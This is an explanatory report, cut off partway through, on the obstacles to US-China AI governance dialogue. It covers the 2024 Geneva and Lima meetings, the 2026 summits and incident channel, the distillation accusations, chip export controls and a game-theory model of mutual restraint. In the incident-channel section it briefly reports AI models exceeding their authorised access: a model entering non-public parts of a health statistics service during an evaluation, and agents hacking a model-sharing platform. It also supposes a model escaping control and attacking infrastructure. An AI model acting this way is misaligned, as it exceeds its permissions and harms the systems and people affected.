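# Barriers to AI governance dialogue between China and the United States, and Hong Kong as a meeting place

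## How China and the United States talk about AI

China and the United States have the two most advanced AI industries, and their officials have met occasionally since May 2024 to discuss the technology's dangers. So far the meetings have produced only one sentence about nuclear weapons, an agreement to keep a dialogue going, and a planned communication line for prompt warnings about serious AI incidents. Scholars, former officials and company staff from the two countries also meet privately, without committing either government to anything.

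People on both sides give similar reasons for talking. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in May 2026 that he wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, shared that worry the same month, citing cyberattacks and biological threats. She also warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, includes her argument among Chinese views from the weeks around that spring's summit.

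### Basic terms

Diplomats classify meetings by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between serving officials who speak for their governments, such as the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Track 2 talks are between former officials, scholars and company staff, who cannot make commitments for a government. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes several such discussions that its writer joined in early 2024, in which Americans asked their Chinese counterparts whether Beijing would accept negotiations outside the United Nations. Track 1.5 talks mix private experts with serving officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. An example would be a closed seminar where a ministry official debates with professors and engineers.

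A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. In the spring of 2026, the most discussed example was Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) anyone can download and run. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. Whether a model is open-weight matters to negotiators because a company can shut off a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

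Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or knowledge abroad, and here they mainly concern AI chips. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was the second-tier H200, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. That same week the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the limits again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

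Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer puts a very large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. American agencies accuse Chinese firms of doing this without permission. Verification means independently checking that another party does what it says. Under the New START treaty, for instance, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to count warheads. China and the United States have no comparable arrangement for AI.

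### Who takes part

The ministries in charge have changed since the talks began. In Geneva, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the delegation, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. The delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's Foreign Affairs Office. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which normally negotiates on global AI governance, did not lead. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. Geopolitechs reasonably inferred from the offices involved that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had once used climate talks, while Washington had sent specialists to discuss technical risk.

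By 2026 economic officials had taken over the talks. Bessent's counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, and China's Commerce Ministry reports on their meetings. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The Foreign Ministry, which ran the Geneva delegation, apparently no longer schedules the talks.

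Each country also has a technical body that works on AI safety. The American one, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and research institutes with no central agency.

Universities and think tanks supply most of the people for unofficial talks. Besides Tsinghua, these institutions include the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, which after the May 2026 summit called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, both state institutions in Beijing, are also active in the debate. In Washington, the Brookings Institution gathered experts in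 October 2026 to discuss how the official dialogue might work in practice, as China Daily reported in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

The American companies are in and around Silicon Valley, with Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Nvidia in Santa Clara. The Chinese companies are more spread out. Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance are based in Beijing, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, and Tencent and Huawei in Shenzhen. Engineers at these companies know the models best, but the published accounts of the Geneva and New York rounds name only officials. Business leaders sometimes play a minor part in diplomacy. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, joined Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026 at the last minute.

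### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in San Francisco the previous November that their officials should talk. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. They gave no details in their readout, but Geopolitechs took the complaint to be about surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI sector, a grievance mainly about chip export controls.

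These complaints barely overlap, since Washington was objecting to what China does with AI and Beijing to American efforts to stop it from building more. The newsletter's author had noticed a similar difference among experts that spring. The Americans wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and whether it would hold its companies to the same standards. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop the technology. Some of them also thought China was ahead on regulation, since its companies already had legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while the United States relied on voluntary promises from firms.

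China also wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for making rules. The American delegation did not respond to this directly, and seemed reluctant even to use words like "rules" and "standards". Afterwards the Americans described the talks as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese described them as "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but they did not issue a joint statement or agree on any project. Geopolitechs called the talks "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but meant this only partly as criticism, because relations were so bad.

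The one substantive agreement of the period came six months later, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. They affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, this was the first time the two countries had confirmed at leader level that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva round with producing the statement. That may be right, though neither side had reported any progress towards it in Geneva.

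The Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It does not settle how far AI may help to detect an incoming missile, sort warnings or advise a commander who has minutes to decide, and it includes no means of verification. Sun Chenghao, another scholar at Tsinghua's security centre, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He proposes that the two governments agree on specific red lines and operational ways of assessing risk, and then bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

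### The gap and the Beijing summit

No second round followed Geneva. According to AI Safety in China, the two governments went two years without a formal discussion of AI risks. Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in restarting the talks after he returned to office in January 2025, though many people had expected him to do so, and any bargaining over AI concerned chips and computing power. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the Track 1 dialogue. In February, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.

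After Mythos appeared, Bessent described the model as a "step function jump" in capability and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. In May, scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited it as a sign of how fast the risks were growing. People in both capitals were now pointing to the same model, though it would be an overstatement to say that it brought the governments back to talks.

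Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement at the time. In a Fox News interview that Geopolitechs reproduces, Trump said he wanted "some guardrails" but that they were hard to set up "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite, counting the planned AI talks among the summit's main achievements.

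The two sides had somewhat different talks in mind. Bessent's stated aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, an aim that leaves American and Chinese laboratories free to race. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off, which suggests a wider agenda. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, said China would exchange safety methods and incident reports but would not join a review system that the United States had designed alone.

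Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. Beijing never confirmed that timetable, and about eighteen weeks passed before they did.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

In early September Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing talks on AI safety risks for mid-month. 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话* (2026), which relayed the story in Chinese, noted that these would be the first formal bilateral talks of Trump's second term devoted to AI. The eventual talks were broader. On 20 September Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan, together with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. A tariff truce due to expire on 10 November topped their agenda, followed by China's exports of rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), a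 repost from Al Jazeera.

Four days later China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the eighth round of trade consultations. The ministry's spokesman said that Bessent and He had held a "first dialogue" on AI during it. The Chinese text in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* specifies that this was the first AI dialogue *under the trade consultation mechanism*, a qualification some headlines dropped. The Geneva dialogue was the first overall. The spokesman listed the trade topics but did not describe what the two men had said about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) adds only that follow-up work would continue under the same mechanism. The same two negotiators now discuss AI in the same talks as tariffs and minerals, which gives AI senior attention but also exposes it to trade disputes.

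Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results afterwards. The American list is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives the full Chinese list, in which AI is the seventh of eight points.

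| | White House fact sheet | Chinese eight-point list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US AI dialogue (中美人工智能对话) |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
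| Term for the technology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

The two governments' lists match in substance, since both report a dialogue with the same purpose and a channel for incidents. The clearest difference is in vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and the White House presented the new term as something the two leaders had agreed on. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports this claim. Chinese officials kept writing 人工智能, the ordinary word for artificial intelligence. The difference may be harmless, but many English speakers take "superintelligence" to mean a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, and in that sense an "SI incident" would be much rarer than an "AI incident". Neither government defined its term in the passage.

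The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese list and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an English bulletin from the state news agency, put it in November. Neither government gave a place or a list of participants, and reporters interpreted the plan differently. The South Korean agency Yonhap, in a story carried by The Korea Times, thought the next exchange was probably the meeting Trump and Xi had already planned for Shenzhen. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, took November as a date for the dialogue itself to convene.

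### The November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the new dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. His remarks, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), go further than the two September lists, which don't mention testing.

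Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside that year's APEC summit. In Xinhua's readout, published as Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi calls for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for AI to stay under human control. Trump calls for more cooperation in several areas, including farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The readout does not report an agreement on AI or a dialogue round.

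American accounts gave more detail. On 20 November, Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If so, the principle from Lima now extends well beyond nuclear weapons. *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. On the day of the meeting, he had also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible, since a president can favour rules agreed with one rival while opposing global ones. However, Xinhua's readout mentions neither the military pledge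 nor the shared rules, so both rest on American accounts alone until Beijing confirms them or someone publishes a text.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. No official readout or wire report of a separate meeting has turned up. Caixin's commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a caption listing the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. The presidents' own meeting may have been the round, as Yonhap had guessed, or the officials' meeting may have been delayed. The officials may also have met quietly, but this seems less likely because the Commerce Ministry had announced the New York talks within days. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

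Four obstacles have kept this record thin. The governments mistrust each other, so they keep much off the agenda. Both restrict travel, which can prevent the people who understand the models from meeting. The two sides work in different languages and have not agreed even on a single name for the technology. They also have unequal technical knowledge and unequal access to each other's models.

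## How mistrust limits what the two sides will discuss

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models. The two governments still met in Manhattan twelve days later and discussed AI, but mistrust kept the most contentious subjects off the agenda.

Mistrust between the two governments involves several different worries. Each doubts that the other puts AI safety ahead of winning. Even if one trusted the other's intentions, it would struggle to check a promise about what happens inside a company's data centre. Officials also worry that the talks themselves could give away secrets or let a rival catch up while negotiations continue. Easing one worry can make another worse. For example, inspections might settle whether a company has kept a promise, but a government that fears spying will not want to admit inspectors.

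### What each side thinks the other wants

Shortly before he met He Lifeng in New York, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In May, he had told CNBC that the discussions would be different if China were "this far ahead of us" (quoted by the news site Domino Theory). Trump expressed a similar concern when he agreed to the incident channel in September, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

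Chinese officials see this as a plan to keep China behind. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, said that China considers Washington's "zero sum" mindset the main problem. In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement could benefit both and there would be nothing to negotiate. Chen does not speak for Beijing, but China's Commerce Ministry made the same complaint that month, when it accused Washington of ensuring that "only the US can win".

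China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a more specific charge in a rare official article that listed six dangers of AI. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a risk to Chinese infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). Bessent also worries about Mythos, but his fear is that criminals or terrorists will get hold of such a model. Both men can say they want to discuss AI and cyberattacks while having different attackers in mind.

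Officials talk tough before a summit partly for the audience at home, so their remarks are weak evidence of what either government would accept in private. Such remarks still make it harder for either side to concede anything in public.

### The distillation accusations

The accusation of 8 September came from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had sent millions of requests to American models and extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Moonshot, for instance, had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to help train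 Kimi K3, according to the agencies. The companies allegedly got around American bans on Chinese users through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and said DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of getting the data.

The accusation is detailed, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and given the wrong period. The error does not clear DeepSeek, but it gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the document.

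The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them. Washington would have little reason to believe Beijing's other promises about AI if Beijing had ordered the campaigns, but if it merely knew and did nothing, a promise to rein in its companies would be worth asking for.

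The next day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning denied the allegations and asked Washington to "stop leveling false allegations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply, saying the charge had no basis in fact or law (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). It argued that distillation is normal, that developers everywhere do it, and that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also called the American bans on users in certain regions unfair terms, imposed by companies that abuse their market position.

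China's Ministry of Commerce had argued along the same lines over the summer, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American officials threatened sanctions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated that statement under the title *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The centre said that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models, but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the ministry would not need to argue that distillation is widespread if everyone believed its denial.

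The charge of double standards is weaker than it looks. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique and object to its use without permission. The Chinese models that American firms learn from are mostly open-weight, and the ministry itself says they are available to companies worldwide, including American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, forbid rivals to train on their models' answers. The ministry's better argument is that those prohibitions are unfair, but that is a dispute about what the rule should be, and even a complete and agreed record of who sent which request would not settle it.

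Neither side could easily check the other's promise to stop. American companies can see suspicious traffic on their own servers, but the resellers strip out the details that would identify the customer. The best proof would be in the Chinese laboratories' training records, which no American can inspect. China has a similar problem, because the agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter" their models' answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web warned that innocent customers could get worse answers without knowing it. A Chinese researcher testing an American model for dangerous behaviour could get them too, and would have no way of telling whether a strange answer came from the model or from the countermeasure.

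The Commerce Ministry ended its reply by saying that China would discuss AI risks on the basis of equality, but would take countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. George Chen thinks the two governments could discuss distillation and AI weapons at later meetings, once they trust each other more. This is probably realistic, but it means the talks are starting without addressing distillation, one of the most concrete grievances between the two countries.

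### Whether chip controls belong in safety talks

Beijing's most persistent request is for Washington to reopen discussion of export controls. US Trade Representative Greer said that the New York talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

American experts have argued about this exclusion since May, when the prospect of talks first became public. Domino Theory set out the main positions. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions and close the gap. He would pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls. In his view, a wide lead would let Washington write the safety rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them.

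Anthropic also wants tighter controls, and argues for them on safety grounds. In a policy memo that May, it said that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time making them safe, and both governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it because the controls hold back its competitors.

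Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage. He argued that if Americans publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes, Chinese engineers and officials will be less willing to discuss technical safety with them. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further, calling the controls "an act of aggression." He would consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, partly because they did not prevent China from building powerful AI.

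The case for trading away US export controls on chips depends largely on whether they work. If they keep China well behind, Washington would give up something valuable. If Chinese companies can build strong models regardless, Washington has less to lose by lifting the controls than Beijing, which resents them, has to gain, so they are a good thing to offer in a negotiation. The controls probably work in part, because Chinese companies have stayed fairly close to the frontier but still want chips they cannot buy.

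Events since May have not fully proved anyone right. The two governments met while the controls were in place and only days after the distillation charge, so such pressure does not rule out talks. But Triolo's warning was about technical depth, and the governments have published nothing technical from the meeting. As for McGuire's fear, Greer's exclusion of the controls applies only to the AI talks. The same negotiators also discuss tariffs and rare earths, so China could ask for chips in return for minerals without mentioning safety.

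China has started to justify export controls of its own on safety grounds. Its commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the list of goods and knowledge that need an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries said they wanted to reduce the risk that AI escapes control or spreads improperly. If Beijing adopts these controls, it will find it harder to call all such controls hegemony, though it can fairly answer that its own are not aimed at one country.

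### When restraint pays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In the same essay, as Lim and Kok report, he wrote that the United States and the rest of the world would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead. These views are consistent, but someone who holds both will want to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, unless China slows down as well. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain by helping to preserve that lead.

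A simple game shows how much trust a mutual slowdown needs. Each country chooses whether to restrain its AI development or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives one country's payoffs, using illustrative numbers, and the other country faces the same table.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing against a restrained rival is worth 3, racing against a rival that also races is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. Mutual restraint is worth the most because racing ahead of a restrained rival brings an advantage but also brings dangerous systems sooner. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if p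 is at least 2/3. A country that sees a 60% chance that its rival will hold back will still race.

A country that learns quickly that its rival is racing, or that a rival's system has gone wrong, can limit the damage. If this early warning raises the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1, restraint is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. This is at least 2 + p, the value of racing, whenever p is at least 1/2. A country with 60% confidence in its rival's restraint would now hold back too, even though the rival is no more trustworthy, because misplaced trust would do less harm.

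Fear of the other side's lead, by contrast, raises the threshold. If a country thinks that holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −4 rather than 0, it needs p to be at least 6/7. Amodei's remark about a Chinese lead suggests this view, and Chinese officials who see American models as a threat to their infrastructure may feel much the same about an American lead. Chip controls can make restraint less risky for the United States by widening its lead, but Chinese officials may take the controls as proof that Washington is racing, and so lower their estimate of p.

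This reasoning fails if racing against a restrained rival is worth more than the 4 that mutual restraint brings. If it is worth 5, for example, racing is the better choice when the rival shows restraint. Racing is also better when the rival races, because it brings 2, while restraint brings 0, or 1 with early warning. The rival's likelihood of cooperating therefore no longer matters. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and call the first version, where trust can be enough, a stag hunt or assurance game. Bessent's statement that nothing else would matter if China won sounds closer to the prisoner's dilemma, though a politician's warning is a poor guide to how a government would rank the outcomes.

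Verification can help even then. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of detecting that the other is racing in time to race too, in which case both get 2. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 3.5, the average of 5 and 2, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Holding back alone is worth 1, and the threshold is again 2/3. Inspections that miss half of all cheating could therefore make a slowdown possible where a hotline alone could not. The real race also lasts for years and involves many companies, so each side has chances to punish cheating that a single-round model leaves out.

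### The fear that talks do harm

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have defended the AI talks by saying they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to win over sceptics in Washington, but officials in Beijing also learn from it that the Americans across the table hope to collect intelligence.

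Bessent said after the New York meeting that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Transparency is a bigger concession for whichever side keeps more hidden or has more weaknesses to hide. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the Americans meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. If a laboratory described how attackers had misused its model, it would also show the other side how to do the same.

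Each side could also suspect the other of using talks to gain time. McGuire worries that China will use them to win the concessions it needs to catch up. Chinese officials could make the same argument in reverse, since he and Anthropic both propose to keep talking about safety while the controls widen the gap. Neither side can easily disprove the charge, because a government that was stalling would behave much like one that was merely cautious.

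Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The two sides might, for example, describe how they test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, without sharing any model's score. That would be useful, but each side most wants to know the other's results.

### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete product of the talks so far, and the Americans designed it to require little disclosure in normal times. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to He Lifeng's delegation that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty, and Chinese officials did not say that day whether they accepted. By the end of the week, both governments had listed the channel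 among the results of Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared it to a nuclear hotline.

In November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it was unclear from public statements who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

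The channel's usefulness depends partly on who staffs it. The Treasury and China's economic officials negotiated it, but a warning about a runaway cyberattack would need to reach people who defend networks, at any hour. A trade official might not understand the warning, and a military officer might assume the worst. AI company staff would probably notice an incident first, but Lim and Kok observe that the plan does not include the private sector.

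Two incidents from the summer show why the threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Bessent spoke of national security events, which might exclude both incidents. In November he spoke of a serious incident involving either side's models, which could include both. With a low threshold, Washington would regularly report American companies' embarrassments to Beijing. With a very high one, staff at both ends might never have used the line before a major crisis.

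Each side's duties after an alert are the least settled. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. But according to EconoTimes' summary, he argues that China and the United States still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack, which the channel is supposed to prevent.

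Earlier communication lines between the two countries have worked badly in crises. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing declined. Better equipment would not have helped, because Beijing was the aggrieved party both times and, in 2023, deliberately stayed silent to show its anger.

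Sending an AI alert as a written notice to an office that is always open might work better than a phone call between ministers. Officials in Beijing could still get the facts, even if they refused to talk or did not want to be seen answering.

Sun Chenghao, the most hopeful of the experts, argues that the two countries do not need to establish strategic trust before opening the channel, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side to establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that the channel is easily achievable as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading an adversary. But he doubts whether anyone will use it effectively. He also expects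 it to change little about the competition itself, since companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. George Chen expects substantive dialogue only after the two sides have built trust.

Sun is right about setting up the channel. The governments agreed to it within a week, in the same month as the distillation accusations, when there was very little trust between them. Using it is harder. If Washington warned Beijing that an American model had escaped its developer's control and was attacking Chinese power stations, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the warning was honest or a cover story for a deliberate attack. Their security minister has already named American models as a threat to infrastructure. They would need either some trust or evidence they could check for themselves, such as logs of the model's activity. Nothing in the public descriptions of the channel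 commits either side to providing such evidence.

Practice in communicating might build some of the missing trust. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before the first emergency. By regularly sending test messages and sharing reports of small, harmless incidents, each side would learn how the other writes an alert and how quickly it answers. This would take little effort, and if one government stopped replying to routine tests, the other would know there was a problem before a crisis began.

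### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

An early test of what the two countries will tell each other came within weeks. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses, which are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public. They promptly reported the findings to the US government and worked with it on what to disclose and when. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in how data is protected* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Korea Times, likewise mentions only the US government as having received the findings in advance.

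No known public record shows that anyone told China before the announcements. The Americans did brief Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Washington may have warned Beijing privately, and neither government would necessarily have publicised it. But it probably didn't, because a warning that named the weak algorithms would have helped Chinese spies attack American systems as well as Chinese engineers protect their own.

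The silence does not show that the incident channel failed, because nobody has said publicly that it is working yet, and a discovery made during a controlled test may not count as an incident. The public announcement also gave Chinese engineers the most useful part of a warning, the advice to move quickly to the newer post-quantum standards, which the findings do not affect. The companies withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

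They also noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". A Chinese company could make the next discovery of this kind, and American banks and hospitals would depend on what Beijing chose to reveal. The two governments have published no rule on whether such a finding calls for an alert.

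## China's limits on foreign travel by AI staff

Some of the Chinese engineers best able to discuss such a finding with American colleagues now reportedly need official permission to go abroad. A published regulation on leaving and entering the country, in force since 15 September 2026, can keep them at home. So can a separate requirement that selected staff at private AI companies get approval before they travel. Beijing has never confirmed that requirement, and journalists know of it only from anonymous sources. News reports often treat the two as one, but an engineer who has broken no rule should be safe from the regulation's exit bans and may still need approval to travel.

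### How the controls grew

China has for years restricted personal trips by senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information, according to *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. In 2023, China tightened the limits for civil servants and employees of state-linked companies as part of a campaign against foreign influence. Prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists also needed permission to travel, and state-owned firms commonly hold their senior executives' passports.

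Most of China's leading AI engineers fell outside this system because they made their names after ChatGPT appeared and worked for private companies. The first sign of change came at the end of February 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China tells AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025), officials discouraged executives from visiting America or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. GZERO Media (2025) noted that the advice came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, and that there was no formal ban.

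In May 2026, Bloomberg reported stricter limits, citing unnamed people. According to its story, carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some engineers had previously needed only to report their trips. The agencies were choosing people for their importance to the country, not simply for their rank or employer. The industry ministry and the two companies did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

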